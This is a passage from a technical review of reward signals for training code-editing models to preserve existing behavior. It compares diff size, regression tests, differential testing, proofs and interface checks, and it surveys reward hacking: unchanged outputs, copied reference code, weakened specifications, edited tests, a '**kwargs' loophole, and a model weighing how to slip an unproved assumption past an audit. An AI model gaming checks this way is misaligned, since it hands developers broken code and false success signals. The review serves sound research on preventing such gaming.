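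These results can't show what the behavioral half of the reward contributed, because neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a model trained on R_sim or R_exec alone. The success rates also combine pre-edit and post-edit tests, so a failure could mean that the model broke existing behavior or that it didn't complete the requested edit. *CROCODIL* shows that one reward can produce smaller edits without lowering success on other models' code, but not whether the trained model causes fewer unintended behavior changes.

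### The reward for leaving code unchanged

After training, the model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases. The reward formula helps explain this, because an unchanged function that still builds gets a total reward of about 0.6. It passes every pre-edit test and, by definition, no post-edit tests, so R_exec is 0.6, and R_sim is close to 1 because nothing changed.

A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's scores 0.75, which is still better than making no edit. That advantage disappears once D_m is about twice D_h, and a correct edit larger than that scores lower than no edit. Because D multiplies characters by lines, an edit reaches this point with only about 40% more of each than the developer's. A model that completes fewer than a quarter of its tasks also has an incentive to make no edit, because doing so scores a fairly safe 0.6, while an attempt will probably fail.

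When the trained model returned a function unchanged, however, the function built in only 19% to 37% of cases, depending on who had written the code. This was probably because other parts of the pull request had changed around it. *CROCODIL* also tested whether unchanged outputs explained the higher build rates. With those tasks excluded, the trained model's output still built more often than the untrained model's on code written by other models.

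A model can maximize any reward for preservation by returning the old code unchanged. A fail-to-pass test prevents this for bug fixes and new features, because the old code fails that test. A refactoring usually has no such test, so Liang and colleagues consider it essential to combine execution checks with a structural criterion, such as whether the duplicated code is gone.

Training for speed has the same gap. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write fast code for graphics processors. The model sometimes copied the reference implementation, which earned the reward for a correct answer without being any faster. The fix was to give a reward of 0 to any answer containing the library calls the reference used.

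### Easy tests and hard tests

A pass rate can discourage edits even without a reward for small diffs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on issues from Python projects. When the reward was simply the share of tests passed, the model's performance soon collapsed. They give three reasons why the pass rate is a poor guide to the quality of a patch:

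- Several tests may check the same behavior, so that behavior counts several times.
- Most tests are pass-to-pass tests, so keeping old behavior outweighs making the requested change.
- Most tests are easy, in the sense that nearly every rollout passes them.

To measure the second problem, they scored a large set of patches by pass rate. The average loss for a patch that broke more than it fixed was 3.71 times the average gain for a patch that fixed more than it broke. This imbalance rewards avoiding risk. In the last steps before training stopped, 58.3% of the positive credit went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

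CodeLift changes the weights of the tests during training. It runs all the rollouts for an issue, puts tests with identical results into one test group, and puts patches with identical results into one patch group. The weight of test group g is

w_g = d_g / (the sum of d over all test groups),

where d_g is the share of patch groups that fail g. A patch's reward is the total weight of the test groups it passes. Tests that every rollout passes get a weight of 0, which loses no information because they can't help rank the patches. If a later rollout breaks one of them, that test gets a positive weight again.

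Patches A to D and the unchanged shop code can serve as five rollouts, scored on the 201 tests from before. By pass rate, C, D and the unchanged code all score 0.995. CodeLift gives 199 of the tests no weight and gives `test_missing_qty` and `test_odd_cents` 0.5 each, so A and B score 1 and the other three score 0.5. Damaging discounts lowers the score by 0.5, as much as ignoring the request does. On the real patches, CodeLift reduced the ratio of losses to gains from 3.71 to 1.08.

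Counting related tests as one group can change whether a patch that preserves existing behavior outscores one that breaks it. A pandas issue required adding deprecation warnings for three internal classes and hiding those classes from a module, while keeping an existing function for constructing data blocks working. One patch added the warnings but failed to hide the classes and broke the function. Another hid the classes and kept the function working but didn't add the warnings. The first patch passed seven of nine tests and the second passed only six, because three of the tests checked warnings. CodeLift counted those three tests as one group and scored the first patch 0.375 and the second 0.625.

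CodeLift also gives credit to the steps within a rollout. Whenever the agent runs tests on its own work, the training system saves a copy of the code and later scores it with the same weights. In a NumPy task, the agent's first fix passed all eight tests, but the agent then rewrote the whole pattern and broke five of them. Scoring the saved copies gave the fix positive credit and the rewrite negative credit, whereas scoring only the final patch would have discouraged both steps.

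The table gives the share of issues solved per attempt:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Gate on all tests | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmonic mean of the two pass rates | 34.5% | 16.9% |
| CodeLift weights, final patch only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| CodeLift with credit for steps | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The method in the third row balances pass-to-pass and fail-to-pass tests by combining a separate pass rate for each. This prevented the collapse but did only about as well as a plain gate, so balancing old and new behavior isn't enough by itself. CodeLift's gains look real but modest, and Xu and colleagues trained each version only once. CodeLift may have done better partly because the gate often gave the model nothing to learn from, since only 47.9% of the gate's groups contained any difference in score, compared with 75.1% for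 CodeLift.

All these percentages measure solved issues. The closest measure of preservation is how often the pass rate fell from one saved state to the next during a rollout. Late in training, such drops were rarer and smaller with CodeLift than with the gate. The weights also favor tests that many patches fail, which is a drawback for preservation. If seven of eight differently behaving patches fail to add a feature and only one breaks old behavior, the feature gets seven times the weight of the regression.

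### Matching outputs and proofs

Rewards based on tests can protect only what somebody wrote down. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SemRep*, come closer to differential testing by using the original program as the oracle. Their training has two stages. First, the model learns to write different programs that produce the same outputs as the original on a set of test inputs. Then it learns to carry out edit requests, with a reward that adds three terms:

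- whether the new program compiles;
- whether its outputs match the original's on inputs where behavior should stay the same;
- whether it passes the tests for the requested change.

The second term is all or nothing, so one mismatch has the same effect as a hundred. On its own, the first stage's formula would also give the maximum score to an exact copy of the original, so another rule has to exclude copies.

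On EditBench, a benchmark of real edit requests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained in both stages passed 57.4% of tasks, compared with 53.7% for one trained only on edits for the same total number of steps. The two-stage model also used a search step, in which it writes an equivalent program before editing, and passed 55.6% without it. These percentages fit a set of 108 tasks, so the difference due to training would be about two tasks in a single run. The comparison also tests the value of the first stage, not of the matching-outputs term in the second. The result is therefore weak evidence that rewarding matching outputs teaches preservation, even though the design is well suited to teaching it.

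Nobody seems to have used interface comparison as a reward for edits, which is a little surprising because it is fast and needs no test inputs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave partial credit for incomplete proofs, since a model that seldom finishes a proof would otherwise almost always score 0. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier breaks a specification into proof obligations, such as showing that an array index is never out of range or that the result has a required property. The reward is the weighted share of these obligations that the model's program satisfies, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 2 for a complete proof. The number of obligations is fixed in advance, so a model can't raise its score by adding easy ones.

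They compared this with a reward of 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. The model was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, and the table shows how many unseen programs it could verify:

| Training | Writing only the proof | Writing the code and the proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
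| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The graded reward made a large difference when the model had to write both the code and the proof, but little difference when it only had to write the proof. This is the best evidence that a behavioral reward can work much better when it scores some failed attempts higher than others.

However, the reward is for meeting a specification, not for behaving like an older version of the program. Two programs can meet the same specification and differ in behavior it doesn't cover. To reward preservation, the specification would have to require that, outside D, the new version agrees with the old one. Poon and Miceli Barone's model rarely produced a valid equivalence proof, so grading partial proofs could be especially helpful when training on such proofs.

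In a partial equivalence proof, the share of obligations satisfied measures progress toward a full proof, not the share of behavior preserved. The proof for patch C fails only at the final division, so the patch might satisfy most of the obligations and still return different totals on 95% of orders. Compiler optimization is a more natural place to start, because the old code already serves as the specification. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies verification-guided reinforcement learning to that task.

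Ma and colleagues also trained a model to fix real issues while proving a separate model of the required behavior. The reward for the patch was the share of failing tests it fixed minus the share of passing tests it broke, plus a bonus for a perfect result. During training, the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% when a second model helped with the proofs. It rose from 62.4% to 68.8% without that help, but with no clear trend. They don't report how often the patches broke existing tests.

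### Scoring the four patches

The shop example shows how the choice of reward changes what GRPO reinforces. Suppose patches A to D are the four rollouts in a group, and patch A is also the developer's edit. All four patches pass both tests, `test_discount` and `test_missing_qty`.

For the *CROCODIL* reward, patch A changes 9 characters on 2 lines, counting a replaced line twice, as before. Patch C changes 10 characters on 4 lines, patch D 17 on 6, and patch B about 130 on 8. D_h is therefore 10 × 3 = 30. For patch C, D_m is 11 × 5 = 55, which makes R_sim about 0.62. All the patches load and pass both tests, so R_exec is 1 for each.

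The third reward requires a patch to pass `test_missing_qty`, match the old version on generated orders outside D, and keep the interface compatible with existing calls. A patch that fails any of these conditions gets 0. A patch that meets all three gets 1 minus 0.02 per changed line, with the deduction capped at 0.2.

Each cell gives the reward, followed by its difference from the group's average:

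| Patch | Tests only | CROCODIL product | Gate, then size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, small) | 1 (0) | 0.75 (+0.29) | 0.96 (+0.51) |
| B (correct, large) | 1 (0) | 0.07 (−0.39) | 0.84 (+0.39) |
| C (stops rounding) | 1 (0) | 0.62 (+0.16) | 0 (−0.45) |
| D (renames a parameter) | 1 (0) | 0.42 (−0.05) | 0 (−0.45) |

As before, the two tests give GRPO no training signal. The product ranks patch A first, but it also makes the faulty patch C more likely and discourages the correct patch B the most. The gate makes both correct patches more likely and both faulty ones less likely.

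Better tests help the product less than one might expect. Adding `test_odd_cents` to the suite makes C and D each fail one of two pre-edit tests, but their R_exec falls only to 0.8. Patch C still scores 0.50, above the group's average of 0.41, and B remains last. Unlike a pure test gate, the product only reduces the reward when a test breaks, so a small enough edit can make up for the reduction.

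This example is only an illustration, because the patches were chosen to expose the difference between text and behavior. They can't show which reward would produce a better model. The product was designed for Rust, where callers can't pass arguments by name and patch D would be harmless. The third reward works here because it is easy to generate orders outside D. In most projects, someone would first have to work out what D is.

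The size deduction can also have more influence than a tie-breaker should. When every rollout passes the gate, the deduction alone determines the differences in reward, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation can magnify them. In a group containing only patches A and B, rewards of 0.96 and 0.84 become scores of +1 and −1. A pass and a fail would get the same scores, so training discourages patch B as strongly as if it were wrong. Skipping the division would keep the effect small.

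*QiMeng-PRepair* deliberately uses a similar order of priorities. It applies its size penalty only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the group's repairs are correct. This avoids pushing the model to make small edits on problems it can't yet solve, where a penalty could lead it to leave the bug in place. The penalty compares the edit with the faulty input, so it doesn't require a reference solution.

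## Errors, cost and gaming when a check becomes a reward

A reviewer can usually dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, with no further effect. In reinforcement learning, nobody reviews the check's results before the training system uses each one to adjust the model slightly. Over many thousands of rollouts, the model can learn from any mistake the check keeps repeating.

ORION, the tool that lists preserved and changed behaviors before writing tests, shows how large this gap can be. On Fu and colleagues' benchmark, it flagged 64% of the pull requests that caused regressions and 44% of the clean ones. Fu and colleagues recommend it as a "non-blocking" assistant, meaning developers see its warnings but can merge the code anyway.

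If these rates stayed the same in training and 10% of rollouts contained a regression, only about 14% of ORION's alarms would be right. A rollout without an alarm would still have a 7% chance of containing a regression, not much below the 10% for all rollouts.

If the reward were 1 for no alarm and 0 for an alarm, clean rollouts would earn 0.56 on average and rollouts with regressions 0.36. A perfect check would give them 1 and 0. ORION therefore rewards clean rollouts more, but the gap is about a fifth of what a perfect check would produce. Whether that is enough depends on what kind of errors ORION makes.

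### Random errors and repeated errors

Random errors mostly slow training down. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they reversed every result in a group of rollouts with a fixed probability. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's score stayed within one percentage point of the score after clean training. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it fell sharply. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, and at 20% the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

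The arithmetic explains why so much corruption does so little harm. Reversing all the results in a group also reverses the GRPO scores. If a rollout's correct score is A and the probability of reversal is p, its average score is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2 this is 0.6A, so the adjustments are weaker on average but still in the right direction. At p = 0.5 they cancel out.

ORION's mistakes would affect individual rollouts, which seems to be worse than affecting whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual rollouts 10% of the time, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. It fell to 0.891 when they reversed the results of whole groups instead, although they ran the individual-rollout experiment only twice.

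*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes random errors mathematically. According to the summary in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), learning can succeed if the check accepts correct work more often than wrong work, and it collapses if the reverse is true. ORION meets the condition for success, since it accepts 56% of clean pull requests and 36% of those with regressions. If its errors were random, training on it could still reduce regressions, though slowly.

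Many of the check's errors are probably systematic. Fu and colleagues expect false alarms when a developer intentionally changes an interface or when an error message differs, and a model trained with the check as its reward would encounter these alarms repeatedly.

Egashira and colleagues planted repeated errors in the checker for an arithmetic task. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at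 the start, so a low initial error rate isn't a reliable safeguard.

A preservation check can accept wrong work by missing a regression, or reject correct work by raising a false alarm. False alarms may be less safe here than the arithmetic results might suggest, because the model in that case could avoid them just by changing its format. If a preservation check flags every changed error message, a model can avoid the alarm only by leaving all messages alone, including those the developer asked it to reword, so it would learn to avoid any visible difference.

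*Trust Your Critic* (2026) gives a measured example of this habit in image editing. The reward added a score for following the instruction to a score for keeping the picture consistent. The model learned to return the original picture, which lost points for ignoring the instruction but got a perfect score for consistency. *CROCODIL*'s trained model returned a fifth of functions unchanged, which may be a milder case.

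### Wrong rewards in real coding tasks

The gaps in ordinary test suites may do less harm than planted errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One version got its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from roughly a hundred generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on unseen tasks.

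In 2,821 cases, a program earned the reward but failed the larger suite, and about half of those programs were actually wrong. But their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the gaps. This is good evidence for small models over 400 training steps, but a more capable model trained for longer might find and repeat such mistakes.

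Tests for changes to whole projects leave larger gaps. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,854 distinct patches that had passed every test for their tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script produced the same result on the old code and the reference patch but a different one on the model's patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong. One patch to pandas, for example, ignored an argument called `into`.

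The rule counts only damage to existing behavior, not incomplete fixes. The 26.1% could be too low, because the rule misses faults that no script exposed. It could also be too high, because when two of the researchers each reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong, they judged only 10 and 12 of them incorrect. Even so, the usual requirement that all tests pass would have given a full score to many patches that damaged existing behavior.

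Zhang and colleagues then turned the scripts into 493 new tests, covering 143 of their 512 training tasks, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model once with them and once without. This is close to a direct test of whether extra preservation checks improve training. Scores on unseen tasks didn't change detectably. The new tests lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points, but the drop was about as large when the researchers used the tests to regrade patches from the model trained without them. So there is no sign that the model learned to avoid these regressions.

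The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from stronger checks. The new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches, and each run lasted 80 steps. The unseen tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whose own tests may miss the same kind of damage.

Tests that reject correct patches had a clearer effect. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a fail-to-pass test that would reject a reasonable fix. In about half of these cases, the test checked for behavior that the issue didn't ask for, so the reward favored models that happened to guess an unrequested change. Repairing or removing such tasks raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, with the number and difficulty of tasks held equal.

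A common shortcut, dropping every task the model never solves, produced no such gain. Most of those tasks had faulty tests (74%, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved). But GRPO provides no training signal when all the rollouts in a group fail, so these tasks wasted computation but did not reinforce bad behavior. The harm came from tasks that some rollouts passed by matching an unstated detail.

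### The cost of a slow check

ORION takes about 870 seconds per pull request, or roughly 15 minutes. A batch of 32 tasks with 8 rollouts each needs 256 checks, or 64 machine-hours. Language model fees are small by comparison, at about $3 to $5 with DeepSeek. A script can count the changed lines in all 256 patches in about a second.

A training run needs many batches. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an estimated 199,662 verifier calls. At 15 minutes each, that many checks would take one machine almost six years.

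*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) sorts rewards into three tiers by the resources they need: simple checks of format and syntax, static analysis that reads the code without running it, and running tests. Diff size and interface comparison belong in the two lower tiers. Masud and colleagues class the tests for resolving issues in real projects as resource-intensive even when those tests already exist. ORION also has to write its tests, which makes it slower still.

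Much of that work needn't be repeated for every rollout, because all eight rollouts for a task share the same request and old code. ORION spends most of its time on the stages that use a language model and on setting up environments, and Fu and colleagues suggest reusing the environments. A training system could also write the tests and record the old code's results once per task. If this took 15 minutes per task and each rollout then needed one more minute, the batch would take about 12 machine-hours instead of 64. But tests written in advance can't be focused on the functions that a particular patch changes.

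Running the slow checks only on rollouts that already pass the project's tests saves more time. If a quarter of the rollouts pass, the number of slow checks falls from 256 to 64. Skipping the failing patches doesn't change their reward if they would get 0 anyway. Masud and colleagues describe a similar design, Posterior-GRPO, which scores a model's reasoning only when its code works.

Test selection reduces the compute needed to run the existing suite. But if its record of dependencies is incomplete, it can skip relevant tests, and a model could repeatedly break the behavior they cover without losing any reward. Running the full suite on a random sample of patches would help expose these gaps.

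Flaky tests, which sometimes fail on unchanged code, can cause a reward to reject many correct patches even if each test rarely fails. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, a reward that requires all of them to pass will reject 18% of correct patches. Running the tests ten times on the old version before training would find most tests that fail 10% of the time, but almost none that fail once in a thousand. Rerunning any test that fails, and counting the failure only if it happens again, is more effective. Random failures would then reject only about 0.02% of correct patches, and the reruns take little extra time.

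Proofs can be fast enough to use as a reward when the programs are small. Ma and colleagues limited their Dafny verifier to 30 seconds per program and a slower Python verifier to 90 seconds. They reused saved results for identical programs and kept verifier processes running between calls. For their largest model, a training step on Dafny programs took about an hour, and the whole reward calculation, including verification, took less than a fifth of that time.

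### Raising the score without preserving behavior

A model can game a reward without intending to cheat. If some rollouts score well for the wrong reason, training makes similar rollouts more likely. The opportunities for gaming differ between reward signals.

When a model is rewarded for small diffs, also requiring working code stops it from earning the reward by changing nothing. But it can still pack several steps into one long line if the reward is based on line count, or write dense expressions if it is based on token count. It may also put new code in a file that the measurement ignores. Such edits look small but are harder to review, which defeats one purpose of keeping them small.

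A model that can see the tests may write code that is correct only on the tested inputs. If it can edit the tests, it may weaken or delete the ones that fail. Differential testing makes both harder, but a patch could keep a full copy of the old function and call it for every input outside D, the intended-change region. That would preserve the old behavior but leave developers with two versions to maintain. A small penalty for diff size would discourage such copying.

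An interface check can also be satisfied in a harmful way. Suppose the check only tries out old calls to see whether they still run. Patch D, which renames `discount`, would fail, but this version would pass:

```python
def order_total(items, discount_pct=0, **kwargs):
    total = sum(i["cents"] * i.get("qty", 1) for i in items)
    return total * (100 - discount_pct) // 100
```

In Python, `**kwargs` collects any named arguments the function doesn't otherwise recognize. With it, the call `order_total(cart, discount=10)` no longer raises an error, but the function ignores the discount and charges the full price. This is worse than patch D because the caller gets no warning. ORION specifically checks for this pattern.

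A proof that code meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. When the reward depended only on whether the verifier accepted the result, the models left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead. More specifications passed the verifier, but fewer were as strong as the reference specifications. In the shop example, patches A and C would both pass a specification that requires only that the total is never negative.

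Yan and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. These specifications had to cover every input the reference covers and guarantee at least as much about the result. The verifier could check both conditions automatically. Slightly fewer specifications passed, but their quality stopped declining.

Preservation proofs have the same loophole if the model chooses D. It could put every order in D, and then any patch would be "equivalent outside D". Someone other than the model has to define D before training starts.

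A fixed specification can also be too weak. Tan rejected programs that altered the given specification, and the average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. But some of the remaining programs met the specification without doing the task. One task required only that the result be at least 0, so returning 0 was enough. In another, the specification included a helper function that already computed the answer. Tan found these cases by inspecting the outputs for five tasks, which is too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak specifications.

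Tan then removed tasks whose specifications were unfaithful or revealed too much. On the remaining tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower scores don't measure how much gaming it prevented.

Using the old program as the specification avoids much of this problem, because the old program gives a definite result for almost every input. Preservation rewards therefore have an advantage over rewards for new features, as long as D isn't too broad.

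### Defenses

Using new inputs for each check helps protect differential testing from repeated errors. Suppose a faulty patch changes the result for 1% of inputs. With the same 100 inputs every time, the check either always catches the fault or always misses it. With 100 new random inputs each time, it catches the fault in about 63% of checks. Its misses are then random, which harms training much less than repeating the same miss. The check will still miss a fault every time if the generator never produces the inputs that expose it, such as a quantity of 0 in the shop script.

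New tests written by a language model need checking too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a benchmark in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones. Zhang therefore runs each added test before releasing it. Zhang also found that 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution, which shows that better tests are needed.

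Protecting the tests is simpler. The training system can run them from a clean copy the model can't edit, and hide the ones it uses for the reward. Ma and colleagues did this for patches to real projects. For proof-writing tasks, they also took intermediate facts from a reference proof, hid them from the model and checked whether the model's proof established them.

When they added these hidden facts to the model's proof as loop invariants, the verifier could assume the facts it was supposed to test, so even trivial proofs passed most of the checks. Testing each fact separately cut the pass rate for trivial proofs by about two-thirds.

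Ma and colleagues also ran an integrity audit on every submission. One part compares the submitted specification with the original, and the other looks for instructions that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. The penalties are large enough that cheating never pays:

| Submission | Score before small deductions |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
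| Verified, but with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption or similar shortcut | −2 or lower |

On the Dafny tasks, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on model size. The failure rate fell during every run, to near zero for the largest model. On a separate benchmark based on real software issues, the rate ended at 0.4% when the model wrote both the code and the proof.

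These results suggest that the penalties work, but the results count only violations the audit can detect. The search for unproved claims relies on a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss constructs that aren't on the list. In one case, the specification was impossible to satisfy, and the model added an unproved assumption. The verifier accepted the program, but the audit penalized it. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

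Once a check is part of the reward, a good score on it is weaker evidence that the trained model preserves behavior. Developers should therefore use at least one check only for evaluation. A slow differential test suits this role because developers need to run it on only a sample of the final model's patches.

### Comparing the five signals

In the table below, cells with numbers contain measurements, and the rest are judgments based on how the method works. The numbers come from different tasks and use different definitions, so they can't be compared directly. "Gradation" means how finely a signal distinguishes between imperfect patches.

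| Signal | Coverage | False alarms | Cost | Gradation | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff size | The largest rewrites contained 12% of labeled contract drift | 64% of the largest rewrites had no such label | Almost none | Fine, but it measures text | Easy: change nothing or write dense code |
| Regression suite | 26% of passing SWE-Gym patches were wrong | Few from pass-to-pass tests, unless they are flaky or check incidental details | From seconds to hours | By test, though most tests are easy to pass | Easy if the model can see or edit the tests, harder otherwise |
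| Differential testing | Caught 64% of faulty security patches | 18% of correct security patches; 44% of clean pull requests with ORION | About 15 minutes per pull request with ORION | Fine: the share of matching outputs | Hard with fresh inputs, apart from the generator's blind spots |
| Proof of equivalence | Every input in the stated domain | None from a valid counterexample, but a correct patch may remain unproved | About 8 minutes per easy compiler case with Trivet | By proof obligation, which doesn't measure the share of behavior preserved | 10% to 45% of early Dafny submissions failed the audit by Ma and colleagues |
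| Interface comparison | At most 32% of breaking changes in a JavaScript collection | 6.5% of AexPy's reports | 81 milliseconds per commit with Roseau | Coarse: the number and severity of incompatible changes | Easy: keep the signature and change the behavior behind it |
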